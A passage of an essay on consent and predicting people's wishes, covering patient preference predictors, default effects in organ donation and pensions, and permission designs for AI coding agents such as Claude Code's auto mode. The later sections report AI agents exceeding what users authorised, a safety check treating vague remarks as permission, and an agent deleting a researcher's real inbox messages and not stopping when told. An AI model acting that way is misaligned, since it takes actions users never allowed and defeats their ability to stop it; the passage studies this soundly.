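Another problem is that the tests compare predictions with the choices people state, which may not reflect their values. Earp and colleagues want a predictor to follow a patient's values, so if she would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, it should still recommend the drug. If she had said no, that recommendation would be scored as wrong.

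### Ninety-nine blue buses in a hundred

In 2018, Sharadin used the legal puzzle of "naked statistical evidence" to explain what is wrong with predicting a patient's choice from her age, education and other demographic facts. Suppose a blue bus runs over a man, and the only evidence is that one company owns 99 percent of the blue buses in town. A civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not, but many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on this figure alone. The company may have trained its drivers better than its rivals did. Similarly, the patient could form her own preferences for her own reasons, and a tool that relies on what similar women prefer does not take them into account.

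Sharadin has since compared using the predictor to criminal sentencing. A judge should consider what makes a particular offender likely to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. Similarly, he argues, whoever decides about resuscitation should consider only what disposes the particular patient to want or refuse it.

In *Messy autonomy*, a commentary on Sharadin's article, John (2018) shares the unease about relying on such tools when a life is at stake. According to Earp and colleagues, John argues elsewhere that a decision for a patient should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account or would have taken into account. S might have thought about her faith, her marriage or her dread of dependence, but she is unlikely to have reasoned that women of her age usually refuse.

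Defenders of the predictor reply that it can use a patient's background without assuming that her background determines, or even influences, her choice. Where she was born may help to predict what she wants because it is correlated with something harder to measure, such as how much she would hate to be a burden. Using that correlation is compatible with her having chosen freely and for her own reasons.

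They also point out that courts presume the defendant is not liable unless the evidence overcomes that presumption. Medicine often has no such presumption. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease has pneumonia and will die without a ventilator, neither using the ventilator nor withholding it is the accepted default, so doctors can consider any evidence about what the patient wants.

This reply is weaker for resuscitation, because doctors normally try to restart a patient's heart unless they have clear reason to think the patient was against it. A statistical prediction of refusal would have to overcome that presumption, much as the bus figure would have to overcome the presumption in the company's favour. Both the Swiss researchers and Sim and colleagues chose to test decisions about resuscitation.

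How much the objection matters depends on what other evidence there is. If S's husband remembers her saying that she would want to live in such a state, it would be wrong to override him because of what other women say. Defenders of prediction need not support a policy of following it whatever the family says. But some patients have no relatives or friends and left no record of their wishes. For them, the usual alternative is to ask what a reasonable person would prefer, which is also a judgement based on other people.

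A statistical figure about an incapacitated patient still fails Renzo's test, because it would be the same if she had decided differently. Any other evidence her doctors could get would also fail. This gives them a reason to use the figure, but not to describe the result as her decision.

### Whether personal data removes the objection

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor partly to answer objections from Sharadin and John. A model trained on S's own words seems to draw on her values instead of other people's. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this answer works only when the model is unnecessary.

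Marchegiani points out that a language model predicts which words are likely to come next. Fine-tuning it on S's emails makes its text more like hers, but text that sounds like S may not reflect what she would want. The model can be expected to predict her wishes correctly, and for the right reasons, only if her emails contain evidence about them.

If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want a feeding tube, her family can read the message. Marchegiani thinks they would learn more from the original than from the model, because training removes details that help people interpret a remark, such as whether S was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago she wrote it.

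If S wrote nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns from its general training. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It might predict S's choice correctly, but only by assuming she would want what similar people want, which is the approach it was supposed to replace. It would also be more misleading than the population predictor, which is openly statistical, because an answer in S's own style could sound to her parents like their daughter speaking.

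Marchegiani instead proposes a tool that would search the patient's digital records and show her family and doctors what she wrote, word for word, with the date, source and context. It would sort the passages into those that support a treatment and those that count against it, and leave people to decide what they mean as a whole.

Marchegiani's argument is strongest when the patient has left either a clear statement or nothing. Many patients probably leave something in between. Over twenty years, S may have turned down two operations, complained about her grandmother's nursing home, taken up rock climbing and prayed every day, without ever mentioning a feeding tube. Marchegiani counts attitudes to risk and religious values as relevant evidence, but no single passage would settle the matter. Her proposal leaves the family and doctors to work out what the passages imply together, although their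 mistakes were the reason for building predictors. A model might combine many weak clues better than they can. Nobody has shown this yet for treatment decisions, and relatives who could see the right passages might also do better than 68 percent.

Earp and colleagues wrote their reply to critics before her article came out, but Starke and Jox had already raised a similar concern, that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the view most common in its general training even if the patient thought the opposite. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem because developers can adjust how strongly the personal material affects the model. They quote another researcher's advice: "let's build them and find out".

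Building such a model would show how accurate it is on average. S's doctors would also need to know whether its answer about her came from her own material. They could ask the same question of a model without access to her emails. If the answer didn't change, her emails had made no visible difference, and her family should give the prediction no more weight than a population statistic. The doctors could also remove particular messages to see which ones affected the answer.

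Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could give reasons for its answer. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then judge how much the email mattered. But language models can invent sources, and a stated reason may not be what produced the prediction. The family would have to find and read the email, so a predictor that people could safely rely on would also need something like Marchegiani's search tool.

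Relatives may also find it hard to disagree with a machine that gives a definite answer. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to see the prediction, unless the patient had wanted it used, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They acknowledge a reviewer's concern that even an optional tool could pressure families to use it, and recommend small, controlled trials to measure that pressure.

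### Using predictions to judge what is good for a patient

These objections are to the claim that a prediction can stand in for the patient's own choice. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider using the same tools instead to help people decide what is in a patient's best interests.

Evidence about other people is much less controversial there. Doctors already use it to estimate how long a patient will live or how likely an operation is to help. What similar people want can also be evidence of what would be good for her, since people usually have some idea of which conditions they would find bearable. Sharadin's complaint has less force because no one has to claim that the prediction expresses her will. Her predicted preference would be one consideration among others, such as whether she is in pain.

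This use gives up the main attraction of substituted judgment, which is meant to follow the patient's own values even when other people think them unwise. If most young women would refuse tube feeding in S's condition, that may be a reason to think that continuing it does her no good, but her doctors could not truthfully tell her parents that S had refused.

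## Whether a default reveals what people want or shapes it

A predictor needs records of what people chose, and in many of those records people left the default unchanged. After a year of the red-tag rule, the office manager knows which owners never tied on a tag. To infer from this whether they are willing to lend, the manager would also need to know whether they would have tied one on if a tag had meant "yes" instead of "no".

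### The same choice under two rules

In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein describe an online experiment they had published the year before. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state. One group read that residents there were not organ donors by default (opt-in), and another read that they were donors by default (opt-out). Both groups could change their status with one click. A third group had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was 42 percent under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out, and 79 percent when there was no default.

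Defaults also affect financial decisions. Before April 1998, new staff at a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up for its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run by an employer. From then on, the company enrolled new staff automatically and paid 3 percent of their salary into a money market fund, though they could leave or change these terms at any time. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared the two groups when each had been there for 3 to 15 months. Only 37 percent of those who had to sign up were in the plan, versus 86 percent of those enrolled automatically.

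Sixty-one percent of the automatically enrolled recruits kept the rate and fund the company had set. Only about 1 percent of earlier recruits had chosen that combination.

Some recruits who were enrolled at 3 percent by default would probably have saved more without automatic enrolment. The policy raised participation by 48.5 percentage points, and 4.4 percent of earlier recruits had picked a 3 percent rate. If all the extra savers had stayed at 3 percent and nobody else had changed, 52.9 percent of recruits would have been saving at that rate. The actual figure was 65.1 percent, so about 12 in every 100 recruits seem to have saved 3 percent when they would otherwise have picked a different rate.

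### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, an opt-out rule raised agreement by an average of 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices.

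A much larger repeat of the organ donation experiment found a smaller effect. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) put the question to 1,446 Americans. Under opt-in, 62.5 percent agreed, compared with 73.5 percent under opt-out and 69.7 percent with no default. The gap between opt-in and opt-out was 11 points, compared with 40 in the original experiment.

Published studies may exaggerate the effect if researchers don't publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Other researchers have argued over the same problem for nudges in general, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option or making it costly. Defaults are one kind of nudge. A 2022 analysis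 of 447 results put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and got 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, they considered the evidence inconclusive, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes how people have interpreted that near-zero average. The correction assumes that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 percent of the published results are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But if most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, the published results would look much the same even if no failures went unpublished. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

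The article adds that even under the corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But even in a bell curve centred exactly on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half averages 0.24. The figures therefore show that the effects of nudges vary, which Maier and colleagues also accept, but not that a new nudge is likely to work. In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reported another null result after correcting for publication bias, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

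The pension result does not depend on any of these averages, and it is too large to be due to chance. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found the same pattern in several years of records from three large firms. Participation was above 85 percent, and savers tended to stay at a low default contribution rate.

The long-run effect on savings is less certain than the effect on enrolment. In Madrian and Shea's company, the average contribution among savers fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay under automatic enrolment. Averaged over all recruits, including those who saved nothing, contributions still rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent. But staff under the old rule kept joining the plan in later years, usually at higher contribution rates. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a passage in which Madrian and Shea report simulations suggesting that automatic enrolment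 might reduce total savings in the plan after only a few years.

### Why people leave settings alone

Johnson and Goldstein propose three explanations. The first is effort, which includes the trouble of filling in a form and the unpleasantness of thinking about one's own death. The second is that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is that people judge the alternatives by comparison with the default. Someone who starts as a donor would lose the satisfaction of helping by opting out, while someone who starts as a non-donor would lose the prospect of an intact body by signing up. People tend to weigh losses more than equal gains, so both keep the default.

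What a person's inaction shows depends on why she kept the default. If changing it was too much trouble, she may prefer either option, but probably not strongly. If she took the default as advice, she made a decision of a sort, which was to trust the employer or government that set it, and she might withdraw that trust if she learned why they chose it. If she compared the other options with the default, it helped form her preference, and she may not have had one before.

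The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. Switching took one click in the organ donation experiment, so physical effort can't account for much of that result. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how much each study's design was likely to involve each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like recommendations or like the status quo, but not where they were harder to change. However, few of the studies made switching very difficult, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Madrian and Shea attribute their results both to procrastination and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

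### Signing up and donating

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. The share of people who counted as consenting was nearly 60 percentage points higher in the opt-out countries than in the opt-in ones, with no overlap between the groups. For the opt-out countries, their famous chart shows how many people had not objected, including anyone who had never heard of the rule. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent psychologists misread the chart. One popular account describes it as showing how many people are willing to donate.

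Actual donation rates differed much less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules, about 16 percent more than the 14.1 under opt-in rules.

Most later comparisons also link opt-out laws to more donation. Midtgaard and Albertsen cite a review whose four best studies all found this link, and a comparison of 48 countries over 13 years that found a similar one. They also cite one study that found the opposite, and warn that publicity around a new law may cause some of the increase. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that the consent rule is one factor among many and urges governments to invest in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

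Following one country over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries. The share of UK families agreeing to donation fell from 69 percent in 2020/21, England's first opt-out year, to 57 percent in 2025/26. The pandemic and other changes may have affected families too, and no part of the UK kept an opt-in rule for comparison, so the fall doesn't show that opt-out laws reduced consent. But if the laws had convinced families that silence meant willingness, the rate would probably have risen.

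### What an unchanged setting shows

When researchers assign people to defaults at random, the two groups should be alike, so the difference in their agreement rates shows how many people go along with whichever default they are given. In the original organ donation experiment, about 42 in 100 would agree under either rule, 18 would refuse under either, and the other 40 would keep whichever default they were given. This assumes that nobody would do the opposite of the default under both rules.

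The same reasoning applies to the other decisions in the table. The last is whether drivers would pay more for car insurance that kept their full right to sue, which comes from a psychological study that Johnson and Goldstein describe. The pension figures are less exact because they compare successive groups of recruits.

| Decision | Yes under opt-in | Yes under opt-out | Follow the default |
|---|---|---|---|
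| Donate organs (2003) | 42% | 82% | 40% |
| Donate organs (2023) | 62.5% | 73.5% | 11% |
| Join the pension plan | 37% | 86% | 49% |
| Keep the full right to sue | 23% | 53% | 30% |

Of every 100 people, 82 remained donors under the opt-out rule in 2003, but only about half of them (42) would have signed up under an opt-in rule. Under the opt-in rule, 58 remained non-donors, and fewer than a third of them (18) would have opted out under the other rule. Inaction is therefore weak evidence of willingness under the opt-out rule and even weaker evidence of refusal under the opt-in rule. Switching away from a default is much better evidence, because it shows a preference strong enough to overcome the default.

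According to the 2023 figures, 85 percent of the people who remained donors would also have signed up if they had needed to, so their inaction is fairly good evidence that they wanted to donate. How much an unchanged default reveals therefore depends on how strongly it affects choices in that context, and nobody can measure this by observing people under only one rule.

Whether a default reveals what people want or shapes it may also depend on how long they think. *The Limits of Defaults* describes four experiments in which defaults helped when people had to decide quickly but made little or no difference when people took longer. The pension recruits had months to decide, but someone who never opens the enrolment form may spend no time deciding.

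These doubts are about silence as evidence, so they leave untouched Saunders's argument that silence can be a way of agreeing.

### Asking without a default

Making people choose removes the default's effect on the result. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* notes that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, favoured this approach for organ donation and speculated that it might register as many donors as an opt-out rule. In both experiments, the rate with no default was within four percentage points of the opt-out rate, which gives their speculation some support.

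But the wording of a question can also affect the answer. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. When there was no default and participants had to answer yes or no, 93 percent agreed to be notified if the option read "Notify me". When it read "Do NOT notify me", three-quarters answered "yes", so only 25 percent agreed to be notified.

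Many participants may have missed the "not". Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt this because acceptance was similarly low whichever answer the form had preselected, but misreading would probably lower acceptance under all three defaults. Misreading would also explain why the wording had the opposite effect on a second question, about receiving information on organ donation. On both questions, most people gave the same one-word answer to opposite requests. On the second, about 75 percent said "no" to "Send me more information", and about 65 percent said "no" to "Do NOT send me more information".

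Better wording would prevent that mistake, but wording can affect people's answers even when the question is clear. Johnson and Goldstein cite a study that described the results of surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer as either survival rates or death rates. The numbers were equivalent, but the description affected the choices of patients, graduate students and doctors.

Predicted approval is an estimate of what someone would say if asked. That estimate is awkward to define if her answer depends on how the question is worded, because the predictor's designers then have to choose which wording to assume.

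### Training a predictor on defaults

If the company Madrian and Shea studied had built a program to predict what its staff wanted from a pension, the predictions would have depended on how the employees in the training data had been enrolled. Among earlier recruits, who had to sign up themselves, 43 percent of white employees and 22 percent of black employees had joined, so the program would have predicted that white employees were about twice as likely to want to join. Among recruits enrolled automatically, the figures were 88 and 81 percent, so it would have predicted little difference. It might also have predicted that most people wanted to save 3 percent of their pay in a money market fund, because that was the default.

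Testing the program on records held back from its training would not reveal the problem. If all the employees faced the same default, a program that had learned the default would still pass the test.

The error can also sustain itself if a company uses the predictions to set the next default. For example, two companies might each have 100 customers who divide as people did in the 2003 experiment, with 42 who agree to share their data whatever the rule, 18 who always refuse and 40 who follow the default. Each company makes sharing the default if most customers appear to accept it. The company that starts with an opt-out rule sees 82 percent acceptance, the one that starts with an opt-in rule sees 42 percent, and both keep their rules. Both will find their predictions confirmed every year, although their customers have the same preferences.

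A company could separate people's preferences from the effect of its default by giving a small, randomly chosen group the opposite default, or by asking them to choose with no default. It should at least record which default each person faced, so that the model doesn't count an untouched setting as a deliberate choice. Personalised defaults, such as a travel site's offer of a customer's usual seat, carry the same risk once customers stop choosing seats and the site counts each accepted offer as new evidence of what they like.

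### When a default serves people well

A default can be good even if it reveals little about what people want. In both organ donation experiments, the opt-out result was closer than the opt-in result to what people said when they had to choose. An institution could ask a well-informed sample of people to choose, make the majority's answer the default for everyone else, and spare most of them the trouble of switching. It would then rely on what the sample said, without having to claim that anyone's silence revealed what they wanted.

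A default is harder to set when the people who keep it differ from those who choose for themselves. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, the people who stayed with the default tended to be the lowest paid. Among automatically enrolled recruits, 74 percent of those earning under $20,000 left everything unchanged, compared with 30 percent of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. About three-quarters of the people who saved before automatic enrolment contributed at least 6 percent of their pay, but they were better paid on average, so a default of 6 percent instead of 3 might have been too high for someone who could barely pay the rent. The company would have had to find out what its low-paid staff could afford, rather than infer it from its keenest savers' choices.

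Some people may have no settled preference about a choice until they face it. When Virginia required people to state a decision about organ donation, more than 24 percent declined. Johnson and Goldstein think that people often form their preferences about donation only when someone asks. If they are right, an institution, which has to pick some default, doesn't override a decision when it picks one for undecided people, but it still shouldn't describe the result as what they wanted.

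### Wanting the result without choosing it

A default that suits a person may still leave something to regret. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) imagines that he keeps kosher, that this matters deeply to him, and that he is weak-willed around bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to take food at eye level, so she puts the bacon somewhere else, and he doesn't take it. He keeps the final say, since he could have taken the bacon with no extra trouble, and he lives by his deep commitments. Both of the concerns Enoch finds in autonomy, sovereignty and nonalienation, appear to be satisfied.

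Enoch thinks that when a nudge leads someone to do what he already wanted to do, the connection between what he wants and what he does is missing. If a diner who keeps kosher sees the bacon and resists it, he avoids it because he decided to. If he passes it by because of where the cafeteria's owner put it, a good explanation of what he ate has to mention her. Enoch compares this to an archer who shoots skilfully but hits the bullseye by a fluke. The same is true of an employee whose company enrols him at a sensible savings rate. He may be free to opt out and glad to be saving, but his own choice isn't why he saves that amount.

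This does not make every nudge wrong. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree and leaves open when losing some of it makes a nudge wrong. He also accepts that no arrangement is neutral, since the bacon has to go somewhere and a pension plan needs some rule for people who don't respond. Many things besides the default help cause any choice, so he asks what a good explanation of the choice would have to mention.

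A predictor faces a similar problem with the employee's record. The employee may well have picked the same savings rate on his own, but the default is enough to explain it, and his record would look the same if he had never thought about the choice.

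## Whether asking protects people better than predicting

Asking gives people a chance to think, which is a reason to trust their answer more than a prediction or a setting they never changed. But people can also say yes without thinking. AI coding agents are useful for studying how often this happens, because some ask for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day.

### Clicking "approve"

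Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets the model Claude write and run code on a user's computer. In manual mode, Claude asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It can also present a written plan and wait for the user to accept it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans.

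Neither figure proves that people are careless. Most commands are routine, so even a user who read every prompt might approve nearly all of them, and a whole plan gives users more to dislike than a single command does. Anthropic commissioned a better test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

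Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. But about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so habituation within the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. People probably take more care with their own files, but they may also have been clicking through prompts for months.

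Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions about code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell. Reviewers might have had good reason to trust the agents more, but Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence better than trust alone.

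People may also approve a prompt without knowing what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, someone who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in the script. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, some to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

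Clicking "approve" without reading is still an act, like signing an unread form, so on the performative account it may count as consent. But it is poor consent, because the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem. It argues that American law has come to rely more on consent over the past half-century, while unequal power, missing information and errors of judgement have cast more doubt on what people's agreement is worth.

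### A check that looks for harm

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it has since become the default on every plan for recent versions used in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, except for some organisations that handle health data. Users can switch back to manual mode. As with other defaults, whether leaving the setting alone authorises anything depends on what users know about it.

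In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without asking permission. For most other actions, a second AI model checks whether the action might do serious damage or goes beyond what the user asked for. If the model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the usual permission prompts return. Users can also write rules that always forbid certain actions or require permission for them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

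The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so the testers' answers would have added very little. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check alone would still have let 11 percent through.

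Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this gap may reflect differences in the people or their work.

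These results are good evidence that the check prevents harm better than habitual clicking does, but much weaker evidence that it follows users' wishes. Every command in the experiment was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Auto mode is far more selective. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but users may not have wanted every harmless action it allowed.

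Suppose Claude renames every file in a project to suit a convention that the user dislikes. Auto mode's check doesn't review most edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. This is a sensible way to avoid prompts when mistakes are easy to fix, but the user would have refused the change and was never asked. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so users may have fewer chances to explain what they want.

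The check takes account of what users have already said. If a user writes "don't push", meaning not to upload changes to a shared copy of the code, the check blocks uploads it would otherwise allow. A user can also approve some blocked actions by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. The check looks for permission the user has already given, rather than predicting how the user would answer a new question.

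A check on whether the user has authorised an action sometimes finds permission that isn't there. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than staff had authorised. Auto mode's check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Ana would make a similar mistake if she treated Ben's loan of his bicycle last Tuesday as permission to take it today.

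Users also differ in what they are willing to permit. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, observe that many proposed systems apply one policy to everyone. Users can customise auto mode's standard rules, but those who never do all get the same definition of acceptable risk.

### Predicting the person's own answer

A program predicting users' clicks in Claude Code could be right 97 percent of the time by always answering "yes." It would also have given the same answer to the dangerous command as 86.4 percent of the testers, without protecting any of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on research with software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so designers shouldn't take them as a wish for the system to approve the same things automatically.

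Researchers have tried to predict more considered answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided which data the assistant could share with which tools in 20 scenarios covering travel, health, finance and other subjects. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could answer yes or no for now and ask to be consulted next time.

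The researchers' program combined two methods. A language model predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones, along with facts such as age and attitudes to privacy. Another model based its predictions on people who had answered similarly. Together, the two methods predicted 85.1 percent of answers correctly. Participants had agreed to 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 69.3 percent of the time.

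The program's accuracy was 66.9 percent without any of the person's earlier answers, slightly worse than always saying yes, and 77.7 percent with answers from one to four scenarios. It therefore beat that simple rule only after someone had asked the person some questions. Its average accuracy also varied between people, from 97.6 percent for the best-predicted fifth to 69.7 percent for the worst-predicted fifth.

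When the program acted only on its most confident predictions, it was 94.4 percent accurate. But those predictions covered only 25.9 percent of the requests, leaving the user to answer the rest.

Wu and colleagues tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of all answers, people asked the assistant to check again next time, so guessing what they would say, even correctly, would go against their request. People's answers also depended on what they thought the assistant needed. When they mistakenly believed it needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time, so a program that predicts their answers accurately will also approve sharing data the assistant doesn't need.

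Norval and Henderson, whose participants judged whether items from their own Facebook profiles were suitable for sharing, also built a more cautious model. It shared an item only if the predicted probability of approval was above a threshold higher than 50 percent. They set this threshold so that the model would withhold about 95 percent of the items that people in the training data wanted withheld. They then tested it on 12 people whose answers were not in the training data.

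The model respected 97.0 percent of refusals but recognised only 32.7 percent of agreements. Its overall accuracy was 65.3 percent, which implies that about half the answers in the test were "yes". Out of 100 items, people would have agreed to share roughly 49. The model would have shared 16 of these, along with one or two of the 51 that people wanted withheld. About one in twelve of the items it shared would have been shared against people's wishes, even though it respected 97 percent of refusals.

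A simpler version, which used only how often a person had agreed before, recognised 57 percent of agreements in an earlier test and wrongly shared 6.9 percent of the items that people wanted withheld. These results seemed better, but Norval and Henderson found that it shared everything from a few people who had agreed to nearly every request and nothing from anyone else, so it was not predicting people's decisions about particular items.

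Norval and Henderson also mention the option of checking with the person whenever the cautious model predicts "share". The person would then answer about 18 questions per 100 items instead of 100. If people answered carefully, nothing would be shared against their wishes, but the system would never ask about 33 items they would have been happy to share.

### Asking always, never or sometimes

How well each approach works depends on how carefully people answer. The table uses Wu and colleagues' results to estimate mistakes per 100 requests for data. The third column assumes that people read every question and answer as they did in the study. The last column assumes that they say yes to half the questions without reading them, and that refusals are equally common among the requests the program is unsure about.

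| Design | Questions | Mistakes if people read them all | Mistakes if they read half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Always predict | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask when unsure | 74 | 1–2 | 13 |

If people read only half the questions, asking every time produces about as many mistakes as predicting every time. Asking also produces worse mistakes if wrongly sharing private data is worse than wrongly withholding it. All 15 mistakes from unread questions would share data the person wanted withheld, compared with about five of the predictor's 15. If only those mistakes mattered, asking would do worse than predicting once people clicked through more than about 15 percent of the questions without reading them.

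Asking only when the program is unsure does best if people read half the questions. If they read every question, it does slightly worse than always asking. But it still leaves 74 questions, which may be so many that people click through without reading.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared permission designs. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only about actions that an automatic check had flagged. A third wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending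 or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Ask about flagged actions | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Follow the user's rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The automatic check flagged all seven unrequested actions, so the people in the second group decided whether to allow each one. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but did not refuse more often. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show how the two designs would compare after months of use.

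People who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, their choices and the many "ask me next time" answers in Wu and colleagues' study suggest that people often want the final say, even if they don't always use it carefully.

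People may want an assistant to do things they didn't request. In the group that decided about everything, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 percent let the assistant read private messages. Yan separates what a task authorises from what a person prefers. Approving the call counts as a failure to block overreach when judged by what the task authorises. But the person may have wanted the call, and in that case a system that refused it without asking would have misjudged their wishes.

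These participants refused far more often than the testers who saw a dangerous command. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, including the amount of money or the recipient. A person doesn't need to read code to decide whether an assistant may read their private messages. Plans in Claude Code may have a similar advantage over individual commands, since users can judge whether a plan describes the work they want.

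Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. They expect that asking for consent to every decision would fail as cookie banners have, because people stop paying attention. They describe an alternative in which an agent learns what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. Where to set the threshold for asking remains an open question.

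A program can be confident and wrong, so Christiano wanted an agent to ask some questions when the stakes are high, however sure it is. Anthropic likewise advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In Wu and colleagues' study, asking when the stakes were high would often have led to the same questions as asking when the program was unsure. The program predicted answers about hobbies and fitness goals perfectly but was right only 59.1 percent of the time about payment details.

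When the stakes are lower, people may prefer to watch and step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Stepping in works only while there is still time to stop or undo the action. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

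Some actions that look minor cannot be undone. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and books at another. The user can cancel the second booking, but the first restaurant already has the address. If the user would have minded sharing it, the agent needed to ask before contacting the first restaurant.

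## People with unusual preferences

Ana's 95 percent figure is accurate for her colleagues as a group, but anyone who relies on it will misjudge the same five people every time.

If 900 of 1,000 people would agree to a request, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone is 90 percent accurate, but it overrides all 100 people who would refuse. A second program identifies 50 of those refusers but wrongly predicts "no" for 70 people who would agree. It makes 120 mistakes, so it is only 88 percent accurate, but it overrides half as many refusers.

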